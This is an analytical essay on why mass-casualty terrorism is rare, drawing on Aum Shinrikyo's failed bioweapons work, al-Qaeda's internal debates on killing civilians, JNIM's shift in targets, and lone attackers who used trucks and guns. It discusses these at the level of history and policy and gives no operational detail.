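Secrecy greatly weakened Aum's weapons program. Danzig and colleagues found that Asahara kept the work among a few leaders, which cut them off from people with useful skills and prevented any honest review of what had gone wrong. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped, often without knowing what the work was for. Although the sect had 10,000 members and a great deal of money, its weapons effort was closer in size to that of a small cell.

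Asahara also chose people badly, valuing religious standing and fundraising success more than competence. The leaders who ran the programmes also did the menial jobs. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but he had little practical experience with bacteria, which the sect was trying to use.

Asahara punished disobedience, sometimes with torture, and his lieutenants exaggerated the progress of their projects to win his favour, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch. Orders came suddenly and with short deadlines, and the rush caused accidents and failures. Because Asahara heard only good news, Aum repeatedly attacked before anyone had established whether its weapons worked. In 1990 its members went ahead with an attack even though their own tests on mice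 had shown no effect.

Fear of the police also slowed Aum's weapons programmes, even though Danzig's team called Japanese law enforcement "remarkably lax". In the autumn of 1990 officers arrested three leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume the biological work until 1992, more than a year later.

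Aum is complicated evidence for technical difficulty, because policing and a leader who could not accept bad news also caused some of the delays. The difficulty of making the weapons made these problems more damaging, since a group that only wanted to buy guns could have succeeded despite them.

### Skill that documents do not hold

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A cook can read in a recipe to knead dough until it is ready, but learns only through practice what ready dough feels like. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article she later expanded into a book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this kind of skill is the main obstacle to biological weapons, and that information and trained staff do not guarantee success without it.

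Most of her evidence comes from state programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, summarises her comparison of them. Written protocols are incomplete because laboratories adapt them and rarely record the changes, so passing on a method usually requires a person who can demonstrate it. Whether the method then works in the new laboratory depends on how it is managed, particularly whether staff trust one another enough to share problems. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and rigid planning led staff to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The American programme had enough scientists but suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation.

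Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's. The constraints are worse in secret programmes, because hiding the work limits who can learn from whom. Asahara's lieutenants also behaved in much the same way as scientists in the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear weapons programmes. Eden reports that those scientists gave Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi unrealistic estimates of progress because they were afraid of them, and both programmes failed.

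Aum's biological and chemical programmes come close to a controlled comparison. They had the same leader, funds, secrecy and fear of raids, yet every biological attempt failed and sarin killed people in two cities. The faults they shared can't explain that difference. Danzig's explanation was that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" that the sect's members lacked, and that the chemical work depended on it less. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two programmes had different staff, but it is better evidence that tacit knowledge matters than the biological failures alone.

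### How much one group can prove

Aum is a single, very odd case. Bleek knows of only one other attempt by a non-state actor to make and release a biological weapon of this kind, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the letters fit the argument about tacit knowledge well, because the person who succeeded had spent his career doing the work, though two cases are still very few.

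Aum made more than half a dozen attempts with biological agents, but Bleek thinks it most likely never had a dangerous one. If so, each attempt repeated the same mistake, and the series counts as evidence of something closer to one failure than to many.

A defender of the technical explanation can answer that the evidence goes beyond Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's comparison of state programmes supports the same conclusion, and those states had far more money and staff than any terrorist group. Aum was also richer than nearly all of its possible successors, so an obstacle that stopped Aum should stop most of them. However, Aum had more money and members than other groups, but hardly better judgement. The Soviet Union also eventually produced biological weapons in bulk despite faked results and bad organisation, though it had decades to do so and no police to hide from.

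Some analysts, including Danzig and colleagues, see Aum's failures as a warning. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that only luck and the sect's strange internal dynamics had limited the harm, and that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart". One insider told Danzig's team that the sect would have succeeded with a few more years. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but "some chambers are loaded", as CNAS (2011) quoted them when it released the study.

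The insider's estimate deserves some suspicion because Aum's leaders habitually overstated their progress. It also depends on the police continuing to leave the sect alone, but the first fatal attack in the capital brought the whole organisation down in eight weeks. Bleek's less alarming view is that the biological failure was overdetermined, meaning that there were several obstacles and any one of them would probably have been enough to cause it. If so, a moderately more competent Aum would also have failed, only at a later stage.

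Some of Aum's faults came from the same source as its will to kill. Any group that plans mass murder has to work in secret, and secrecy cut Aum's leaders off from skill and criticism. The belief that made them want to hasten the end of the world also made Asahara impossible to contradict. A group with Aum's intentions and the patience and habits of a good laboratory may therefore be rare. Such a group is still possible, since al-Qaeda's leaders combined patience with a wish to kill thousands. But their plan for the 2001 attacks did not depend on laboratory skill, so it is unclear whether a group like theirs could have acquired it.

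Bleek also gives a reason why past failures may be a poor guide to future danger. Aum's members kept trying after every setback, and the lack of consequences encouraged them. With little sign of hesitation, they moved from strangling one man with a rope to trying to poison whole districts. A failed attempt is therefore partly a sign that more will follow. In the expected-harm formula, a low success rate reduces the danger less if failure does not also discourage people from trying.

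The barrier could also fall with time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley published her book in 2014, just as new gene-editing methods were spreading, and Eden asked whether her claims would hold for them. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an admiring summary of the book, accepts its argument only "given current technology". In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Researchers have since begun to test this claim.

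Even if the technical barrier holds, it only partly explains why mass-casualty attacks are rare, because it applies to weapons that take laboratory skill, and most mass-casualty attackers have used bombs and guns. Tucker thinks a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people in Tokyo than sarin did. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the sect became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services worldwide, which may have drawn attention away from more conventional violence. Aum had rifles and the money to buy more. Technical difficulty cannot explain why groups with ordinary weapons so seldom kill as many people as they could, and some of these groups have decided against doing so.

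## Al-Qaeda and its critics: arguments over killing civilians

Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States in September 2001, but the evidence suggests that it sometimes holds back, mostly from killing people whose support it wants. Members of the movement argued for years about whom they could lawfully kill, and its leaders scolded affiliates for killing too many Muslims. In early 2003 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, reportedly called off a plan to release poison gas in the New York subway. If even a group like this shows restraint, that could explain part of why mass-casualty attacks are rare.

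### The New York subway plot

In June 2006 the American journalist Ron Suskind made public an al-Qaeda plot to attack the New York subway with cyanide gas. *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from his book *The One Percent Doctrine*, describes an informant inside al-Qaeda whom Suskind called Ali. According to Ali, al-Qaeda's chief in Saudi Arabia, Yusuf al-Ayeri, had told Zawahiri that a cell had travelled to New York in the autumn of 2002, studied the subway and was 45 days from attacking it. Zawahiri cancelled the attack, and Ali did not know exactly why.

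The FBI declined to confirm the story, according to Fox News' *Book*, but a New York police spokesman said his department had known of the plot and taken precautions. ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* (2006) cited law-enforcement sources who said senior al-Qaeda figures had discussed the plot, but there was no evidence of a cell in the United States ready to carry it out. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, was more doubtful. He said that such specific reports are usually invented, that Zawahiri was too isolated to control a plot in New York, and that a team in position would have gone ahead. His last argument assumes al-Qaeda would not hold back a team that was ready, but a disciplined group might well do so.

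Later accounts support Suskind, but not all are independent of him. In the memoir *Nine Lives* (2018), a former British spy in al-Qaeda who calls himself Aimen Dean also describes the cancellation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024), an anonymous reader's review of the memoir, Dean's real first name is Ali, and Suskind's book ended his spying career by exposing him. The two accounts probably rest on the same man. GrogNews' *Al Qaeda and WMDs* (2010), a blog's copy of a news report, mentions a possible second source, a message from Zawahiri that American eavesdroppers intercepted. George Tenet, who ran the CIA in 2003, also reported the cancellation in his 2007 memoir. Zawahiri probably did stop some kind of plan, but it is much less certain that anyone was in New York waiting to carry it out.

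Whether the cancellation shows restraint depends on Zawahiri's reason, and the accounts disagree about it. In the intercepted message, he said that he was dropping the plot for "something better". Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's efforts to find out whether al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction, accepts this explanation in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. He thinks al-Qaeda's leaders heard about the plot late and considered it too minor after the 2001 attacks. Officials at the time also feared that Zawahiri had a larger attack in mind. Suskind describes Vice-President Dick Cheney asking whether Zawahiri had found the plot too small for a "second wave", or whether American pressure on al-Qaeda had forced him to stop.

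Dean gives a strategic reason. Orton (2019), in *The Memoir of a British Spy in Al-Qaeda*, summarises it as Zawahiri's fear that a gas attack would help the United States justify invading Iraq, by seeming to show that Saddam Hussein had given al-Qaeda such weapons. The invasion was then only weeks away. This would count as restraint, but there are two reasons for caution. First, in Suskind's account the informant did not know the reason, while the memoir gives one fifteen years later, though Dean may have learned it in the meantime, since he went on spying until 2006. Second, the memoir quotes one of bin Laden's closest aides in 2001 hoping to provoke the Americans into invading Iraq, though al-Qaeda's leaders may have changed their minds about invasions after losing their Afghan base later that year.

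None of these accounts gives a moral reason for the cancellation, and it is unclear how many lives it saved. Officials in Suskind's account imagined as many dead as in September 2001. The reviewer of Dean's memoir concludes that even the most ambitious version would have killed only a handful, in which case the attack would mainly have caused fear.

If Mowatt-Larssen is right that Zawahiri was waiting for a bigger attack in 2003, this was not restraint, because a leader who waits for a bigger attack wants more deaths, but it could still make attacks rarer. He argues that al-Qaeda's leaders could certainly have carried out small attacks with crude materials by 2010, but that the 2001 attacks had set a standard few plans could meet. This kind of ambition lowers the attempt rate in the expected-harm formula and raises the severity of the attacks that remain. Mowatt-Larssen (2011) warned that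 another large attack might be coming because he thought al-Qaeda was in the middle of an "attack cycle". In September 2025, CTC Sentinel (2025), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, reported that the group had carried out no spectacular attacks abroad for many years. Al-Qaeda never carried out the bigger attack in the United States that Zawahiri may have been waiting for.

### Rulings for and against mass killing

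Al-Qaeda's members wanted to know that Islamic law allowed what they did, and its scholars reassured them with fatwas, or religious rulings. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. About a dozen were American, and many of the others were Muslims. Dean, who was working in an al-Qaeda weapons camp, asked one of the group's scholars how to answer people who objected. The scholar cited a medieval jurist, Ibn Taymiyyah, who had allowed Muslims to kill other Muslims whom an enemy was using as human shields.

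Dean looked the ruling up in the library of al-Qaeda's guest house in Kabul. It concerned Mongol armies that forced captives to push siege towers towards the next city's walls. Ibn Taymiyyah let the defenders kill the captives because the whole city would otherwise die. Dean saw no resemblance between those captives and the office workers and passers-by in Nairobi. He had already been uneasy about suicide attacks, and he left al-Qaeda later that year.

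Bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was an Islamic duty. According to Mowatt-Larssen, Bin Laden argued that even weapons forbidden by Islam were justified against American dominance. In May 2003, a few months after Zawahiri stopped the subway plot, the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published a treatise that reached a similar conclusion by arguing from reciprocity. He claimed that the United States had killed nearly ten million Muslims, and that Muslims could therefore kill as many Americans. His total counted deaths that he blamed on America directly or indirectly, and by his reasoning every American was answerable for all of them. The Saudi authorities arrested him, and he withdrew his views on television that November. In 2015 he reportedly pledged allegiance to Islamic State from prison.

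Abu Khabab, al-Qaeda's leading weapons maker, never swore loyalty to bin Laden and disliked attacks on civilians. When Dean imagined using poison gas in an attack like the embassy bombings, Abu Khabab answered sharply that scholars would first have to agree on a fatwa. Other groups later tried to use his designs without asking any scholar.

Al-Qaeda's most damaging critic was Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, also known as Dr Fadl, who had sat on its first top council and had led the Egyptian group Al Jihad, which Zawahiri later led. Al-Qaeda had used two of his books to indoctrinate recruits and justify killing. In 2007, from an Egyptian prison, he announced a new book that rejected the group's violence. *An Al-Qaeda Mastermind Questions Terrorism* (Wright, 2008) reports that he wrote that Muslims may not kill civilians, including Christians and Jews, unless they are actively attacking Muslims. That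 rule would forbid the 2001 attacks and the embassy bombings, whereas most of al-Qaeda's internal critics objected only to Muslim deaths.

Sayyid Imam wrote his book while imprisoned by the Egyptian government, which wanted such a book. In his longer account, *The Heretic* (2008), the American journalist Lawrence Wright concedes that Egypt's security services may have been involved in it. But many of Al Jihad's leaders endorsed the book, which Wright took as a sign that the organisation was finished. Zawahiri thought it dangerous enough to answer at length in *The Exoneration* (2008).

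The leaders of the Islamic Group, another violent Egyptian movement, had a similar debate in prison before Sayyid Imam changed his mind there. One of them, Karam Zuhdy, told Wright that they grew older, read books and came to feel that others had manipulated them into violence. Raising the subject was risky for them, which suggests that some of the change was sincere. But the state had jailed more than 20,000 Islamists by then, so defeat may have influenced them as much as reading did.

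Nobody can count the attacks that such arguments prevented. Dean believes scholars could turn many young men away from jihad by exposing the misuse of texts, but his reviewer suspects he is generalising from his own experience as a bookish man. The rulings are weak evidence of restraint, because al-Qaeda usually found a scholar who would approve what it had already done.

### The cost of killing one's own side

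Al-Qaeda's leaders worried more consistently about public opinion. In July 2005 Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whose al-Qaeda branch in Iraq was bombing Shia civilians and filming the beheading of hostages. He warned that ordinary Muslims would find this hard to accept and that the movement needed their support. The US government published the letter that October, and Zarqawi's group called it a forgery. Letters that American forces took from bin Laden's house in Pakistan in 2011 contain similar complaints about affiliates whose attacks killed Muslims and lost the movement sympathy, but they also show that he still wanted to kill Americans.

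Zarqawi ignored the advice, and the results supported Zawahiri's argument. In November 2005 his men bombed three hotels in Amman, the Jordanian capital, and killed about 60 people, many of them wedding guests. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Jordanians with confidence in bin Laden fell from about 60 per cent in 2005 to about a quarter in 2006.

According to the constituency argument, which generalises from cases like this, a group that depends on a population has a reason to spare it. Piazza (2009), in *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?*, tested a version of this argument on attacks from 1998 to 2005. He separated groups with concrete aims for a particular population, such as a national territory, from groups with abstract aims on behalf of all believers, such as al-Qaeda and its affiliates. The groups with abstract aims were deadlier, and this difference explained much of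 the high death toll from Islamist terrorism, which many people had attributed to ideology. An obvious explanation is that a worldwide community of believers can't withhold taxes from a group or report it to the police as a village can.

Support is only one possible brake. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019), in *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation*, studied British and transnational jihadists, the British extreme right in the 1990s and animal liberation activists. They found that members had five broad kinds of reason for going no further:

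- more violence would be counterproductive;
- it would be wrong;
- it would not fit their image of themselves;
- some of the people it would hurt were not really the enemy;
- it would damage the organisation.

Zawahiri's letter to Zarqawi relies on the first reason, and Sayyid Imam's book relies mainly on the second. The study describes brakes on violence but does not measure how well they work, so it can show that militants argue about limits but not how many deaths those arguments prevent.

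Hosts can also limit what terrorist groups do. According to Orton, the Taliban, which sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, told Australia through Dean that it would keep the groups under its control from attacking the 2000 Sydney Olympics. It hoped to win some international goodwill.

### JNIM's change of targets

JNIM, the al-Qaeda coalition in the Sahel, is the clearest recent example. Terrorism deaths in Burkina Faso fell in 2025, mainly because civilian casualties dropped by 84 per cent. The Institute for Economics & Peace says that jihadists in the region are attacking civilians less as they try to win "hearts and minds" and consolidate the territory they have taken. More than three-quarters of the people JNIM killed that year were soldiers or police. Africanews' *Sahel accounts for nearly half of all terror related deaths* (2026) also attributes the fall in deaths to a change of strategy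 rather than better security.

Residents describe the same change in *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and Crowe, 2026), for which Reuters interviewed seven people living under JNIM in central Mali. In one village, militants had threatened to cut the throats of anyone who questioned their interpretation of Islam. Five years later, they were collecting taxes, giving food to the poor and preaching without threats. After a wave of attacks in April 2026, the group also released a video of its fighters processing captured soldiers for release, whereas militants had executed prisoners after earlier victories.

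JNIM has an obvious interest in looking better than the state. It recruits on the state's brutality, and would lose its best argument if it killed more civilians than the army does. According to the Institute, 71 per cent of recruits to extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa named abuses by government forces as the tipping point for joining. Reuters' *Burkina, Mali troops kill more civilians than jihadists do, data shows* (2026) uses ACLED figures to report that soldiers and allied forces killed 918 civilians in Mali in 2025, while JNIM and Islamic State's Sahel branch together killed 232. In Burkina Faso the figures were 523 and 339. Garofalo's *JNIM Beyond the Battlefield* (2026) analyses an interview in which the group's commander in Burkina Faso presents himself as a religious and political authority as much as a soldier.

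The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The Institute counted 1,532 deaths from terrorism in Burkina Faso in 2024. Even if all of them had been civilians, an 84 per cent fall would leave about 245 civilian deaths in 2025, well below ACLED's 339 for only two groups. The Institute also found that groups are less likely to claim attacks near borders, especially attacks on civilians. Some of the apparent restraint may therefore be a failure to claim killings, although a group that hides its massacres also cares about public opinion.

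There have been serious exceptions too. According to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso Islamist Armed Group Commits New Atrocities* (2026), JNIM killed at least 38 civilians in three incidents in north-eastern Burkina Faso in early 2026, including at least 34 executed on a single day.

Control may explain the fall as well as restraint does. Thomas Morgan, lead author of the Index, says in ADF Magazine that more control over territory "paradoxically leads to less terrorist activity", particularly against civilians. Corinne Dufka, who has studied Mali's jihadists for over a decade, told Reuters, "The stronger they have become, the less brutal they have to be". Jihadists do not need to massacre villagers who already obey them. This still fits the constituency argument, but it means the calm could end wherever people resist.

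In *Victory for al-Qaeda's Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe* (2026), Fulan Nasrullah, a security analyst in the region, doubts that JNIM has become moderate at all. He argues that its rank and file are too radical to settle for an Islamic state in Mali and want to erase the region's borders. If he is right, JNIM's aims are closer to Piazza's abstract type, and its present behaviour may change once it no longer needs local help. During the April 2026 offensive, a suicide truck bomb at the defence minister's home killed him, his wife and at least two of his grandchildren.

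In mass-casualty attacks, restraint has changed who JNIM kills more than how many. The group carried out 19 of the world's 50 deadliest attacks in 2025, but only one of its ten deadliest targeted civilians.

### Terrorism as a way of belonging

The political scientist Max Abrahms explains the shortage of effective terrorism differently. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he argued that people join terrorist groups mainly for close ties with other members and only secondarily for political ends. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, extends this idea in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. If members mostly want comradeship and status, they have little reason to look for the deadliest possible attack. Low death tolls could then be explained without moral or strategic restraint, because most groups would never have tried to maximise deaths.

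Abrahms listed seven habits of terrorist groups that make little sense for people pursuing political aims. For example, the groups attack civilians even though this fails to win their demands, reject compromises, change their platforms, often leave attacks unclaimed, fight rivals with the same programme and refuse to disband after success or failure. He found that none of 28 well-known campaigns had achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. In a larger count of 648 groups from 1968 to 2006, 4 per cent obtained their demands.

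Branwen also cites how al-Qaeda and its members handled money. Al-Qaeda in Iraq spent much of its budget on members, including payments to the families of dead and imprisoned fighters. Zawahiri reprimanded operatives in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done. A would-be suicide bomber flew to Detroit in 2009 rather than Houston or Chicago because the ticket was cheaper. These choices seem odd for an organisation trying to do as much damage as it can.

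Much of this evidence shows that terrorism fails, but that doesn't show that terrorists are insincere about their aims. Armies and companies also pursue real aims badly and argue about expenses. Concessions are also a poor measure of al-Qaeda's aims, because the plan Dean describes was to provoke governments into overreacting, wait for uprisings and let jihadists fill the power vacuum, trusting God to do the rest. He also describes comrades who believed in the prophecies they were trying to fulfil. They enjoyed one another's company too, but people can have both motives.

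Restraint and belonging would leave different traces:

| What to observe | If restraint limits deaths | If belonging limits deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies whom supporters do not mourn | Large attacks on them continue | Large attacks are rare against everyone |
| After a backlash from supporters | Attacks on supporters fall | Little changes while the group stays close-knit |
| Leaders' letters about cancelled attacks | They discuss deaths, law or public support | They discuss members' safety, status and unity |
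| Members who quit | They object to the victims | They leave when friends leave or die |

JNIM fits restraint much better than belonging on the first two observations. It killed fewer civilians while still killing soldiers in large numbers, and a group that existed mainly for companionship would be unlikely to keep storming barracks. Dean's departure after the embassy bombings also fits restraint, though he is only one case. Surviving letters support both explanations. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's spending on its members fits belonging, but the group still killed a great many people.

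The belonging thesis seems stronger for small groups in peaceful countries, where members have few military aims and companionship may be most of what the group offers. But it does not reliably predict low death tolls, because members who want status may try to earn it with a massacre. Branwen quotes bin Laden's remark that people naturally prefer a strong horse to a weak one.

### Groups that did not hold back

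Islamic State is the main exception to this restraint. It grew out of Zarqawi's branch in Iraq, which Zawahiri had tried to correct. In CTC Sentinel (2019), the researcher Tore Hamming traced the split to a trend in Afghanistan in the late 1980s that was always at odds with al-Qaeda's identity. In 2004, Dean told Turki al-Binali, later one of Islamic State's best-known clerics, that Muslims had a religious duty to save Muslim lives, and al-Binali rejected the idea.

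Islamic State also used brutality to attract attention and enemies. Its leaders openly hoped that killing Western hostages would draw Western armies to Dabiq, a Syrian village where a prophecy places a final battle. Good Morning America reported that Zawahiri, in a later video, appeared to criticise Islamic State indirectly by arguing that true fighters seek people's consent before ruling them.

In 2025 Islamic State and its affiliates aimed nearly 54 per cent of their attacks at soldiers and police, yet almost two-thirds of the people they killed were civilians. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo they carried out seven attacks that killed at least 20 civilians each, on targets such as villages, churches, hospitals and funerals. Like JNIM, Islamic State had territory, taxpayers and a need for recruits, so having a constituency is not enough to stop a group from killing civilians. Its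 leaders may have cared more about foreign recruits, some of whom were attracted by the violence, than about the people they ruled.

The Armed Islamic Group in Algeria massacred large numbers of civilians in the 1990s, under fatwas that bore the name of a cleric in London. The victims were Muslims whose support the group needed. Hamas governed Gaza and depended on the people there when its fighters attacked Israel in October 2023. The victims of that attack were outside the population Hamas depended on, so it contradicts only the idea that having a constituency makes a group less violent towards everyone.

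This kind of restraint protects some people from some armed groups, for as long as the group needs them. It offers little protection to foreigners, soldiers or members of another sect, and al-Qaeda's leaders never stopped wanting to kill Americans. It also requires an organisation, because a lone actor has no taxpayers to lose and no leader like Zawahiri to tell him to stop. Only his own inhibitions, his limited means and the police restrain him.

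## Trucks and rifles: how the deadliest lone attackers killed

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, killed 77 people in one afternoon. His bomb in Oslo killed eight, and 69 died in his shooting attack on a political party's youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had no organisation behind him, yet he killed more than five times as many people as Aum Shinrikyo did on the Tokyo subway.

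Three later attacks also killed many people with ordinary means. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The New Orleans truck attack followed in January 2025, and a father and son carried out the Bondi Beach shooting that December.

| Attack | Killed | Planning | Earlier contact with the authorities | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | 77 | Years | Customs had passed his name to the security service | He surrendered |
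| Nice, 2016 | 86 | Months | A conviction for violence that spring, but no intelligence file | Police shot him dead |
| New Orleans, 2025 | 14 | At least two months | Minor offences about twenty years earlier | Police shot him dead |
| Bondi Beach, 2025 | 15 | "Many months", police allege | Australian intelligence had investigated the son in 2019 | Police killed the father and wounded the son |

### What the authorities knew

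Breivik spent years preparing and writing a long compendium of his political views. According to the criminologist Paul Gill's book *Lone-Actor Terrorists*, he told court psychiatrists that the only measure of his attacks' success was how widely the compendium spread. Norway's official inquiry found in 2012 that the security service could have learned of him beforehand, but did not conclude that the service could have stopped him. He surrendered when armed police reached Utøya, more than an hour after he started shooting.

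Police knew the Nice attacker, Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel, as a violent petty criminal, not an extremist. French courts later convicted two of his associates of terrorist conspiracy, so a strict definition might not count him as a lone actor. The FBI concluded that the New Orleans attacker, army veteran Shamsud-Din Jabbar, had acted alone. He had visited the city twice in the two months before the attack.

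Parts of the account of the Bondi attack are still allegations. The son, Naveed Akram, had not entered a plea to 78 charges by late October 2026, and his case returns to court in February 2027 (The Jewish Chronicle, *Prosecutors ask for more time in Chanukah Bondi Beach terror attack case*, 2026). Police documents describe months of planning (Irish Examiner, *Police allege Bondi shooters had ‘tennis ball bomb’*) and firearms training outside Sydney (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Bondi Beach shooting suspect conducted firearms training with his father*, 2025).

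ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, assessed the Akrams in 2019 and judged that they neither held violent extremist views nor intended violence at the time. After the attack, its head asked someone from outside the agency to review that decision. In ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), he told senators that ASIO stood by the assessment and that his officers had not known the two men were planning anything, because they appeared to have hidden it carefully. ASIO's account may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it because the review is classified.

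A royal commission is examining the Bondi attack. Its interim findings were that Australian law had not hindered the agencies, but that counter-terrorism's share of intelligence funding had "significantly declined" between 2020 and 2025, according to LSJ's *Royal commission hands down interim report on Bondi terror attack* (2026). The commission withheld a chapter on what the agencies did before the attack to protect the criminal trial. Its final report is due on 14 December 2026.

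The attackers in all four cases were known to some authority, but only the Akrams had drawn attention as possible extremists, six years before they attacked. The police could hardly have picked out the other three by looking harder at people with similar records, because many people have a minor conviction or appear on a customs list.

### Ordinary means

Of the 192 people killed in the four attacks, 184 died in the truck and gun attacks and the other eight in Breivik's bombing. Jabbar and the Akrams also brought home-made explosives, but these killed nobody. McKinnell (2025), in *Bondi gunmen filmed 'firearms training' and threw explosives into crowd, court told*, reports that none of the four devices at Bondi went off. The part of each plan that took technical skill did the least harm, or none, which fits the lesson of Aum's failures.

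ASIO had expected an attack of this kind. When it raised Australia's threat level in August 2024, it said the most likely attacker was an individual or small group with easily obtained weapons, who would turn to violence with little or no warning. Islamic State and al-Qaeda have both urged followers to attack with whatever they have.

Simple weapons do not make a very high death toll likely, however. Apart from Nice, vehicle attacks up to mid-2017 killed about five people on average. The toll at Nice was a rare extreme even among vehicle attacks, as expected from the heavy-tailed distribution of attack sizes.

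### Jenkins's question

Millions of people can drive, and in some countries millions own guns. If a truck or a rifle is enough to kill dozens of people, technical difficulty cannot be what keeps such attacks rare. After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Brian Michael Jenkins, who has studied terrorism for decades, asked in RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017) why such attacks don't happen almost daily, since they need little preparation or skill.

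Jenkins began by estimating how many Americans might be sympathetic enough to attack. In Pew Research Center surveys, 5 per cent of America's estimated 3.3 million Muslims held favourable views of violent jihadists. Counting only adult men, he arrived at about 60,000 people. The 20 jihadist attacks in the United States since September 2001 had killed an average of about five people each. If each of the 60,000 had carried out an attack of that size, 300,000 people would have died. If one in a hundred had, the death toll would still have exceeded that of the September 2001 attacks.

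In fact, 25 homegrown jihadists had carried out attacks in nearly 16 years, and they had killed fewer than 100 people. That is one attacker for every 2,400 supposed sympathisers, or about one in 38,000 in any given year. (Jenkins gives the share as a few ten-thousandths of one per cent, but 25 out of 60,000 is about four hundredths of one per cent.)

The figure of 60,000 is uncertain, because people who tell a pollster they have a favourable opinion of a militant group may know little about it or may only be angry with the American government. Counting only the 1 per cent who said that suicide bombing and similar tactics were "often justified" gives about 12,000 men by the same arithmetic, of whom one in 480 attacked. The estimate also leaves out other ideologies, such as Breivik's. Even if the true number of sympathisers were a tenth of Jenkins's figure, more than 99 per cent of them would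 not have attacked.

Policing accounts for only a small part of the gap between the number of sympathisers and the number of attackers. Jenkins reports that the American authorities had thwarted more than three-quarters of known plots. If the thwarted plots involved about as many people each as the completed attacks, there were somewhat more than 100 plotters in all, or roughly one for every 600 sympathisers. Police therefore cut the number of attackers to about a quarter of what it would have been, but only a hundred or so of the 60,000 sympathisers had joined a plot at all. The effect of policing could be smaller than this because, as Jenkins concedes, some thwarted plots would never have become attacks. It could also be larger, since arrests probably deter people who are never counted.

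### Approving of violence and committing it

Jenkins's main answer is that few people who support violence are willing to commit it. Most people who enter the jihadist world online go no further. They can boast, threaten enemies and urge others on, then turn off the computer. Propaganda reaches those who look for it, but it is hard to persuade someone from a distance to commit murder, especially if he will probably die doing it.

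Research on attackers gives this some independent support. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the general public. Earlier studies had listed the problems in attackers' lives without measuring how common those problems were among everyone else. The attackers more often held attitudes that supported crime or violence and more often had contact with extremism. The general public had experienced stressful situations more often and had more protective factors. No single factor predicted violence.

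Stress and grievance are therefore too common to explain who attacks, while a moral outlook that permits violence is less common. But the researchers surveyed the public and relied on existing records for the terrorists. Newspapers and court files may leave out ordinary disappointments that a survey respondent would report, so the finding on stress is less certain than the one on attitudes.

Lone mass murderers without a political cause are also rare, even where weapons are plentiful. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) combined data on 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 people who had committed mass murder alone, nearly all from a period of about 25 years. Together they average about seven a year in a country of some 300 million people. The datasets come from open sources and leave out domestic and gang killings, so the true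 number is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for such attackers to be common. The two groups also overlapped considerably, with every profile in the study including both terrorists and mass murderers. However, nearly half of the terrorists fell into a "stable" group with few of the usual problems, compared with about a fifth of the mass murderers.

It would be circular to infer a shortage of willing attackers from the rarity of attacks and then use that shortage to explain the rarity. The survey comparison and the figures on mass murder help because they do not depend only on counts of terrorist attacks. They are still indirect evidence, since nobody has found a way to measure how many people would be willing to kill strangers.

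The means available to attackers affect how many people each one kills. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) recommends that Australian governments give priority to a consistent national firearms agreement and a gun buyback. Such measures would mainly make attacks less deadly, while people's inhibitions against killing keep attempts rare.

### Plans that leak

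Some people who are willing to attack reveal their extreme views or intentions to someone else, deliberately or not. Researchers call this leakage. In 2014 Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks. In 79 per cent of cases other people knew about the person's extremist ideology, and in 64 per cent family or friends knew that he intended to commit terrorism. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) reports that others knew of the person's grievances, ideology and wish to hurt people in 86.5 per cent of cases.

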